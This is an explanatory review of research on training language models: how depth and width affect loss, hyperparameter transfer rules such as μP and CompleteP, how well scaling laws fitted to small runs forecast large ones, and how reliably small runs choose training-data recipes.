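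Some differences between models may also not show in their pretraining loss. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, trained more than 200 versions of T5 with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on language-understanding tasks. Pretraining loss depended mostly on size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but the fine-tuned scores depended strongly on shape. In one pair, a 12-layer model with very large feed-forward networks had better pretraining loss, but a 32-layer model scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher on three collections of tasks. Tay and colleagues recommend deep, narrow models, which matched the standard T5-base with half as many parameters. They trained every shape with the default T5 software for the same number of steps. They also warn that changing a given dimension had different effects in small, medium and large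 models, so the best shape at small scale may not be the best at large scale.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared a 36-layer model with a 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The deeper model had the higher average benchmark score throughout training. This is one pair of runs, and they don't mention tuning the two shapes separately. The formula 12Ld², for L layers of width d, gives a width of about 1,530 for the deeper model and 3,060 for the shallower one. The deeper model was therefore about 42 times as wide as it was deep, and the shallower one about 340 times. Because the shallower shape is so extreme, the result is weak evidence for making models deeper than usual.

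Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue the opposite. Their 32-layer model of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, while their 64-layer model of width 2,816 reached 2.417. The paper gives the deeper model's size as 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in others. The formula supports the lower figure, which makes the deeper model about 7% smaller than the 32-layer one. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, this size difference accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.12 gap in loss.

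Fahim and Karim argue that the training signal fades on its way back through many layers, so the earliest layers hardly learn. But they trained all 30 models with the same peak learning rate and the same random seed, with no adjustment for depth. Some of their evidence is also thin. At width 512, a 24-layer model did worse than a 16-layer one by 0.033, which is less than the difference of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs of a small model, and a 32-layer model did nearly as well as the 16-layer one. Fahim and Karim's rule of thumb is that the number of layers should be at most 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. That would limit their 3-billion-parameter model of width 2,432 to 19 layers, yet it had 40 and was the best of the five they tried at that size.

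The studies agree better in the middle of the range. At 1 billion parameters, Fahim and Karim's models with 12, 24 and 48 layers differed by less than 0.03. The studies disagree mostly about very deep models, which are the most likely to suffer from a badly chosen learning rate. Fahim and Karim say that methods for stabilising deep networks might raise the limit. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes one such method, which let BERT-style models train with as many as 768 layers and keep improving with depth. Because the deeper models kept the same width, they had more parameters, so the experiment can't show whether depth was the best use of them.

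### Why a small model's settings fail on a wide one

Researchers usually tune the learning rate on a small model, but the best value can change a great deal as the model grows. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained plain transformers with standard settings for 2,000 steps. The best learning rate was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024, so a value tuned on the narrowest model would have been ten times too high for the widest.

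*Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, is a set of rules that corrects for this. Greg Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and tested it on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The reasoning behind the rules starts with one number in a layer's output, y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, where each input x is about 1 in size.

1. Before training, the weights w are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows with √d. Starting weights with a typical size of 1/√d keep y at about 1 for any width.
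2. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own recent size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small its gradient.
3. These movements don't cancel. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so the changes tend to push y in the same direction. Together, d changes of size η move y by about d × η.
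4. A model eight times as wide therefore changes its outputs eight times as much in one step. Dividing the learning rate by eight restores the original change.

The token embeddings don't need this correction, because the model looks up a single row and never sums over the width. The output layer sums over the width, and one common version of μP divides its scores by the width ratio. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so μP raises the weight decay of the hidden layers to keep their weights shrinking towards zero at the same rate.

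### Rescaling for depth

μP was designed for changes in width and leaves depth alone. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so a deeper model adds up more contributions. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiply each contribution by a factor that depends on the number of layers L:

new total = old total + L^(−α) × layer output

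At the start of training, the layers' contributions are roughly independent, so their sum grows as √L, and α must be at least 0.5 to stop it from growing with depth. During training, the layers' changes tend to line up, so each layer should account for about 1/L of the total change. A layer's change is the multiplier L^(−α) times its weight change, so the learning rate has to vary as L^(α−1). For α = 0.5, the learning rate is halved when the depth quadruples. For α = 1, the learning rate stays the same because the multiplier already scales each layer's change by 1/L. Dey and colleagues call the α = 1 version *CompleteP*.

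Their argument for α = 1 uses a layer with two weights, A and B, applied one after the other. When training changes them by a and b, the product changes by Ab + aB + ab. The first two terms are linear in the changes, and the last comes from their interaction. After rescaling, the linear terms shrink as 1/L and the interaction as L^(α−2), so the two shrink at the same rate only if α = 1. With α = 0.5, the interaction's relative size falls by a factor of 8 between 2 and 128 layers. The deep model's learning is then closer to linear than the shallow one's, so there is little reason to expect the same settings to suit both.

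The following table applies the rules to a proxy with 2 layers of width 256 and a target with 32 layers of width 2,048. The target is 8 times as wide and 16 times as deep.

| Setting in the target, relative to the proxy | μP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of starting weights in the layers | ÷ √8 ≈ 2.8 | ÷ 2.8 |
| Learning rate of the layers' weight matrices | ÷ 8 | ÷ 8 |
| Weight decay of those matrices | × 8 | × 8 |
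| Learning rate of the token embeddings | Same | Same |
| Output scores | ÷ 8 | ÷ 8 |
| Contribution of each layer to the total | Same | ÷ 16 |

As the model grows, CompleteP also shrinks ε, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. Gradients become smaller in larger models, so an ε that was negligible in the proxy could otherwise dominate the denominator of Adam's update.

Dey and colleagues tested the rules on models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. With standard settings, μP or α = 0.5, the best learning rate changed as depth increased, and settings tuned on 2 layers didn't reliably lower the loss of deeper models. With CompleteP, the best learning rate and the best size of starting weights stayed the same. When each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with a suitable batch size and weight decay, CompleteP still gave the lowest loss, but the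 differences were smaller because the loss depended less on the exact learning rate.

They then repeated the comparison of shapes, with settings tuned on 2 layers, at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. These are the losses at the largest size:

| Rules | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Penalty for the deep shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
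| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

About half of the penalty for extreme depth therefore came from settings that no longer suited the model, and the other half remained. CompleteP reached the same loss as the μP models with 12% less compute at 32 layers and 34% less at 179. With CompleteP, the width could fall to 12 times the number of layers before the loss rose by 1%, compared with 39 times under μP. For the same number of parameters, the parameter formula gives about 96 layers at the first ratio and 44 at the second.

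The best ratio of width to layers rose with size, from 32 at 50 million parameters to 43 at 300 million and 62 at 1.5 billion. Extending this trend to 7 billion gives a ratio of about 80, which lies between the 128 of Fahim and Karim's 32-layer model and the 44 of their 64-layer one. The 64-layer model's shape could therefore explain some of its deficit, but the unadjusted learning rate probably explains a good part of it. A small proxy model that copies its target's ratio will be slightly wider than ideal for its size. This should raise the loss only a little, since the loss changes slowly around the best shape.

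It is still unclear how special α = 1 is. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025) that the learning rate also transferred across depth with α = 0.5, and their largest model did slightly better with it than with α = 1. They had corrected the rule for ε in the embeddings and added a normalisation step inside attention, but the learning rate still transferred without that step. They also noticed that Dey and colleagues' public code did not follow the paper's own rule for ε. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both the code and their table of rules. A small error in one constant may therefore determine whether a transfer experiment succeeds.

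Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derive another rule, in which the learning rate falls with depth to the power 3/2. Quadrupling the depth therefore divides the learning rate by 8, whereas CompleteP leaves it unchanged. The two rules start from different set-ups. Wu and colleagues shrink each layer's starting weights as the network gets deeper, instead of multiplying the layer's output by a fixed factor, and their theory analyses a single step of plain gradient descent at the start of training. Neither rule would hold if the learning rate came from one scheme and the layer scaling from the other.

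### Longer training and larger batches

μP and CompleteP cover the size of the model, but a proxy run is usually much shorter than the target run as well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell by about √κ when they trained κ times as long at the same batch size. If a researcher tunes on 10 billion tokens and then trains on 300 billion, the tuned rate would be about 5.5 times too high. Earlier work by Bjorck and colleagues, which they cite, put the exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, instead of at 0.5. Over the same thirtyfold increase, that range corresponds to anything from 3 to 11 times too high.

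A larger batch has the opposite effect. Its gradient is less noisy, so the learning rate and weight decay can both rise with the square root of the batch size. If the batch grows in proportion to the training data, the number of steps stays the same and the correction for batch size cancels the one for data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed that the learning rate then transferred almost perfectly, though they expect this to fail for very large batches.

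The shape of the learning-rate schedule doesn't carry over as well. For each of five training lengths, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules in which the rate could only stay level or fall. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run. A short run benefits from an early drop in the rate that would slow down a longer run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested the whole set of rules on a much larger model. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens, with separate settings for 13 kinds of component, such as the embeddings and the attention matrices. They then applied the rules, without further tuning, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. When all components shared one set of tuned values, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach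 the same loss as with separate settings. The large model needed only about 1.3 times as much. Separate settings still helped at the larger scale, but far less than the small model's results suggested. The researchers don't know whether the rules became less accurate or whether separate settings simply matter less in large models.

### Do the rules hold for other architectures?

Several recent models combine attention with *state-space layers*, which carry forward a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The theory behind μP doesn't cover these layers, but Seo and colleagues found that plain μP still worked for such hybrids. In each of the seven architectures they tried, including one made only of attention layers and one made only of state-space layers, the best base learning rate stayed the same across widths from 256 to 1,024. In another test, the best rate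 for a hybrid with 58 million parameters (8 layers of width 256) was also the best for one with 624 million (32 layers of width 1,024).

"The best" here means the best on a coarse grid, where each value was about three times the last. A smaller shift could have gone unnoticed, which may be why Seo and colleagues saw none between 4 and 32 layers even without a correction for depth. Most of the runs were also very short. Their largest comparison of learning rates used a model with 1.24 billion parameters but only 492 million tokens, less than half a token per parameter. They also trained one model of that size on 24.9 billion tokens with the transferred rate. It trained without trouble, but they had no run at another rate to compare it with, so it's unclear whether the transferred rate was the best.

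The usual way to check a μP implementation is to train models of several widths for a few steps and see whether their internal values stay the same size. Every set of rules failed this check on the hybrids, including the one that worked. μP also worked with AdamW, but the learning rate for Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, did not carry over under Muon's own recommended scaling.

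A researcher who tunes a proxy on a small, heavily repeated subset may choose a learning rate that mainly suits memorising the subset, then use that rate for the target model. Seo and colleagues compared seven architectures on WikiText-2, a corpus of 2.4 million tokens that was repeated about seven times in each run, and judged the learning rates by training loss. On held-out text, the best rate under μP was ten times lower. On their two larger datasets, the best rate was the same for training loss and held-out text in 209 of 218 cases.

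## How well do small models predict the loss of large ones?

When every model trains with settings that suit its size, loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Researchers can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. Some of these predictions have held over a thousandfold increase in compute. The best-known failure came from choices that distort the results of small runs but hardly affect large ones, and it led several companies to build models too large for their training data.

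### The formula

Most researchers now use the formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from their runs. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

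Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them from a partial reconstruction of the same data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the new values as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by 22%. The table applies these constants to two models with 20 tokens per parameter.

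| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Limited size, A/N^α | 0.357 | 0.081 |
| Limited training, B/D^β | 0.356 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.53 | 1.97 |

The irreducible loss, E, makes up 72% of the smaller model's loss and 92% of the larger model's. A forecast for a very large model therefore depends mostly on E. Researchers can't measure E directly, so they have to infer it from how the curve bends, and the curve bends only slightly in small runs.

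The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

because at that point making the model slightly larger lowers the second term by exactly as much as it raises the third. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^a, with a = β ÷ (α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5. Size and data then grow at the same rate, and the best token-to-parameter ratio is the same for every budget.

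### From small runs to a forecast

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the usual procedure, which follows Hoffmann and colleagues:

1. Train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, with the same architecture and data recipe. The learning rate and batch size have to suit each size, whether through μP or through separate tuning.
2. Measure the loss of every model on the same text.
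3. Find the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Researchers usually compare logarithms of the losses and add up the errors with the *Huber loss*. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single bad run doesn't bend the whole curve.
4. Repeat the search from many starting values, because it can settle on a poor solution. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.
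5. Put the target's N and D into the formula.

Before the last step, it is worth leaving the largest runs out of the fit and checking how well the formula predicts them.

Each training run can supply more than one data point. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Forecasts were much more accurate when the fit used losses from throughout training instead of only the end. This is surprising because the learning rate is still falling at the earlier points, which the formula does not account for.

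The loss is erratic at the very beginning of training, so measurements from that period had to be excluded. For two model families, Pythia and Meta's OPT, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Many academic proxy runs are only 10 billion tokens long, so this cutoff would discard them entirely. Choshen and colleagues also found that discarding roughly the first tenth of a run was often enough, which is more practical for short runs.

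### Forecasts that came true

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek accurately predicted the loss of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. If model size and data shrink by the same factor, that corresponds to a model about 32 times smaller. The largest of the small models would then have had about 2 billion parameters, which is still large for a university group.

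Hoffmann and colleagues used their scaling laws to estimate the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their estimate was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. One of their three methods for estimating the best size compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets. The largest of these budgets was 3 × 10²¹ operations, and training Chinchilla took about 190 times as many. The result confirms that the smaller size was better than Gopher's, but two large runs can't show that 70 billion was the best size.

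Prediction accuracy also varies between model families. To save compute, Choshen and colleagues borrowed some of the constants in their prediction formula from other families. They predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter version. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT, the same method was off by 37% when it used an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% when it used a 30-billion-parameter one.

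König and colleagues point out that small runs can't show by themselves whether a law will hold at the target scale. Testing that requires training a larger model, which DeepSeek could do because it was going to train the target anyway. Companies have little reason to publish forecasts that missed, so the published successes probably make the method look more reliable than it is. Several studies that König and colleagues cite found that a law holds only while the mixture of training data stays the same, so a researcher who changes the mixture has to fit a new law.

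### Why did Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised researchers to train very large models on relatively little data and to stop well before the loss levelled off. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, the recommended model would be 155 times as large under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73, but 32 times as large under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.5. GPT-3 and Gopher followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice and were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

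Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens, so at the budgets they compared, the learning rate had barely begun to fall. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this suspicion and several others with more than 900 training runs. Their models had 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from a close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a web corpus:

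| Set-up | Exponent a (best model size grows as C^a) | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Plus the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Plus a shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Plus a learning-rate decay planned for each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without the decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

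The exponent to compare with the first row is the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly, because their better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.

The three changes that mattered most all have their largest effect on small models. Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute estimates. That layer accounts for most of the compute in the smallest models and little of it in the largest, so the estimates were much too low for small models.

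The *warm-up* is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should train on only 100 million tokens, so it would finish long before the warm-up ended. Small models did better if they trained past the warm-up, which made it seem that they needed an enormous amount of data. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

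The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because at about 524,000 tokens per batch, 100 million tokens allow only 190 updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size, and also adjusted β₂, which controls how long earlier gradients affect the AdamW optimiser's estimate of gradient size. The shorter warm-up and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but made almost no difference at the largest.

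Learning-rate decay lowered the loss, and it helped more as compute grew, but it hardly changed the recommended model size. Porian and colleagues reproduced Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent with a constant learning rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation that Kaplan and colleagues' error came from taking measurements early in training, before the models had converged. But Porian and colleagues also took measurements partway through longer runs in their final set-up.

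Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation by calculation. They rewrote the formula with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants to leave out all embedding parameters, then simulated 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74, or 0.78 with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the embeddings, the relation between compute and the best model size isn't a power law at these sizes, so a straight line fitted to the curved part is too steep. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

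The two studies differ on how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song needed no other cause, but they were trying to explain the corrected exponent of 0.73, not the 0.88 that Porian and colleagues reproduced. The models they trained were also tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time. Porian and colleagues' account is more complete because they worked at about the scale of the original study and changed each factor in training runs.

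Their result is also encouraging for small experiments. After the corrections, the best model size they predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, although that compute was about 23,000 times their largest budget. Chinchilla's size is itself only an estimate of the best size, since nobody has measured the true optimum at that scale. As a more direct test, they trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted curve. All the runs behind the last row of the table took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the compute for Pythia-1B. The search for good settings took another 2.04 × 10²⁰, but they calculate that searching only on models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with a fourteenth of the compute.

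Hoffmann and colleagues found that the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget. Companies often train small models on many more tokens because small models are cheaper to run once trained. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. To predict the loss of such a model, a scaling law fitted only to runs near 20 tokens per parameter would have to extrapolate in the ratio as well as in size.

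### Can other researchers reproduce a scaling law?

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published fit the reconstructed data poorly. Those constants imply that the best model size grows as C^0.46, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues' new constants imply an exponent of 0.51, which is closer to what Hoffmann and colleagues found with their two other methods.

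The old and new constants both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the old constants predict 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. If the new constants are right, a model would need about ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach 1.92.

Researchers can check a fit like this only if they have the data, and usually they don't. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 shared their measurements or models. Most didn't report any meaningful check of the fitted law, and only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Of the papers that gave the number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

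Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time. The models in their own set had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only those with up to about 100 million, the recommended token-to-parameter ratio changed a great deal. The recommendation also depended on which ratios they had tried. Above 10²² operations, fitting runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommendation below 18, and fitting runs with at least 22 gave one above 22, so a researcher who tries only ratios near the expected one is likely to get a recommendation close to it.

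The best learning rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times the best rate for their 1-billion-parameter models, and using a single rate for all sizes gave very different scaling laws. Even the starting values for the curve fitting could change the recommendation.

These are serious warnings about the best ratio of data to parameters, but weaker evidence about forecasts of loss. Li and colleagues mostly compared the recommended model sizes with one another and with those from earlier laws, and they did not have a much larger model of their own to test them against. Loss changes slowly near the best ratio, so two laws can give quite different model sizes and still predict nearly the same loss.

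Choshen and colleagues report that changing only the random seed can alter a model's loss by up to 4%, though at one point they give 3.5%, citing earlier experiments with random restarts. They therefore treat an error of about 4% as the best that a forecast can usually achieve. On a loss of 2.53, 4% is 0.10, and by the formula with the newer constants, lowering the loss by that amount would take about 2.4 times as much compute.

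That figure is an upper limit, and many groups see less variation. Kaplan and colleagues' repeated runs of a small model differed by about 0.05. But even a few unlucky runs can spoil a law fitted to three or four models. In Choshen and colleagues' data, adding a larger model, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, sometimes made the forecast worse. They recommend using at least five models of different sizes, and found that several small ones were often more useful than one large one. Some extrapolation is still clearly better than assuming that the target would do no better than the best small model, which gave an average error of 18%.

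### Small models need much more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that scaling laws hold at much smaller sizes than most researchers believe, and that poor tuning hides them. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million to check their choices, and tested the forecast on a model with 268 million. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and used the best ones in the fit.

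| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate one reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the 134-million-parameter model. With only four tries, small models will usually look worse than they should, while larger ones often won't, which changes the slope of the curve.

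A margin of 0.1 bits per character is also wide. If a token averages about four characters, the margin equals nearly 0.3 in the loss per token used above. That width may explain why 64 combinations were not enough, even though at least one would almost certainly fall within the margin.

Other improvements helped once the tuning was good. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test model, and letting the learning rate decay reduced it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues found that the method of counting parameters made little difference to how well the law predicted loss. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who were studying the best model size, because a law fitted with a consistent but unusual count can predict loss well and still give a misleading estimate of the best size.

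The search takes little compute because the models are small. If data grows in proportion to parameters, trying 256 combinations at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters takes about a third of the compute of a single run at 1 billion. Most of the search's compute goes to the 34-million-parameter models.

These results weaken the case against models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model size and amount of data, but they didn't search nearly as widely as Lourie and colleagues. Porian and colleagues' small models gave a sensible scaling law only after similar corrections, which also supports Lourie and colleagues' explanation. But Lourie and colleagues did not repeat Li and colleagues' analysis, so we don't know whether a thorough search would have fixed the problems Li and colleagues found.

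The largest target model in the test also had only 268 million parameters, which is eight times as many as the largest model in the fit but far below production scale. A model with 268 billion parameters would be a thousand times as large and, at the same token-to-parameter ratio, would need a million times the compute.

### Two curves through the same points

Even perfectly tuned runs may not contain enough information for such a long extrapolation. If researchers always choose the best model size for their compute, the formula simplifies to

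L = E + K/C^γ

where K and γ are constants. Suppose that a small run with one unit of compute has a loss of 3.5, and a run with 100 units has a loss of 2.8. One curve through these points has E = 1.7, K = 1.8 and γ = 0.107. Another has E = 2.0, K = 1.5 and γ = 0.137.

| Compute | Loss if E = 1.7 | Loss if E = 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.107 | 3.095 | 0.012 |
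| 100 | 2.800 | 2.800 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.372 | 2.427 | 0.054 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.111 | 2.228 | 0.117 |

A third run with 10 units of compute would hardly help, because the two curves differ by about 0.01 at that scale, and changing the random seed can easily have a larger effect. At a million units, the curves predict losses of about 2.11 and 2.23. If the second curve is correct, reaching 2.11 would take almost 200 times as much compute as the first curve predicts. The researcher could average many runs at 10 units to reduce the noise, but a run at 10,000 units would separate the curves more clearly.

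Even when E is known, uncertainty about the exponent γ makes predictions less reliable. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that this effect grows in proportion to the logarithm of the distance between the small runs and the target. If γ is wrong by 0.01, the predicted avoidable part of the loss is wrong by about 2% at ten times the compute and about 10% at 10,000 times. Estimating E as well adds uncertainty, because a higher E can partly offset a steeper curve.

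Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same problem in four published sets of training runs, including those of *Chinchilla Scaling* and Llama 3. They fitted a curve to each set using a version of the standard procedure. Then they looked for other constants for the curve that matched the runs at least as well, and used them to forecast losses at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic curve as under the most optimistic one.

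Part of that range comes from poor curve fitting. The standard search had missed the best possible fit, leaving a total error 2% to 180% above the minimum, and a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But even good fits can disagree widely. In a synthetic example, two curves with total errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of about 75 in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search method that finds the full range of forecasts from nearly optimal curves. It divides the possible constants into regions and discards a region only after proving that nothing in it fits well enough. The resulting range has no probabilities attached, so the true loss may be much more likely to fall in the middle than at the ends.

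Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with different samples of runs, each containing 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their values of E varied widely. Researchers who compare two designs by extending both curves far enough are therefore comparing two poor estimates of E. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues trust comparisons near the sizes they trained more than the predicted ranking of designs at very large scale.

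## Do small runs pick the right training data?

To find out whether small runs pick the right data recipe, someone has to train large models on every recipe, including those that looked worse in the small runs. This is expensive, and most developers train a large model only on the recipe they picked.

### How often the small run is right

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Earlier public collections covered at most six recipes. The 25 include well-known web corpora such as C4, versions of the Dolma corpus without its code or its Reddit posts, corpora filtered for quality with varying strictness, and three blends of Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus. A full run used about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion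 tokens. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours.

Each model's score was its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The better of two recipes is the one with the higher average score across its three 1-billion-parameter models. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of those pairs that the small experiment puts in the right order. Guessing would get about half of them right.

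The simplest method is to train every recipe at one small size and assume that the ranking will hold at larger sizes. At 150 million parameters, this ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Each run took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same amount. Partly trained larger models predicted the ranking as well as fully trained smaller ones that had used the same compute, probably because an unfinished learning-rate schedule affects all the recipes in much the same way.

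The main alternative is to fit a scaling law to each recipe and compare the forecasts. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps, first predicting the loss L with a scaling law of the form L = E + K/C^γ and then converting the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a, b, k and L₀ are constants fitted to the small runs, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The curve is S-shaped because accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, then rises as the loss falls and levels off. None of the eight tested variants of this approach made better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute.

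If recipe A is better at 150 million parameters but recipe B improves faster and overtakes it before 1 billion, ranking them at 150 million will get that pair wrong, while a scaling law could get it right. Magnusson and colleagues saw the recipes' curves cross frequently, but had trouble telling real crossings from noise. However, the standard scaling-law forecast missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, enough to reverse many close pairs. A variant with separate terms for parameters and tokens was off by 65 points. Because every run had the same token-to-parameter ratio, the two quantities always grew together, and the fit could not separate their effects.

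This doesn't rule out better scaling laws. Each forecast used one seed per model size, and the learning rates and batch sizes came from a general rule rather than the wide search that Lourie and colleagues found small models need.

### Some benchmarks separate recipes sooner

The average over ten benchmarks hides large differences between them. ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, ranked the recipes reliably with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, was little use until the proxies passed a certain amount of compute, after which its rankings improved steadily. Decisions based on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, were hardly better than guessing unless they used partly trained copies of the target model itself.

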